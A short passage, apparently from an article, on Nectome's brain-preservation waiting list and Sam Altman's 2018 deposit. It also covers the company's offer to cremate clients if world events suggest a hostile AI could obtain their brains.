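Sam Altman considered this kind of insurance before most AI safety researchers had entered the field. In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported that he was one of 25 people who had each paid Nectome a refundable $10,000 to join its waiting list, and that he assumed his brain would one day be uploaded.

Nectome now also lets clients leave instructions in case AI goes badly. Clients can specify which world events would make staying in storage too dangerous, and the company says it will cremate them if those events occur, so that a hostile AI cannot get their brains.
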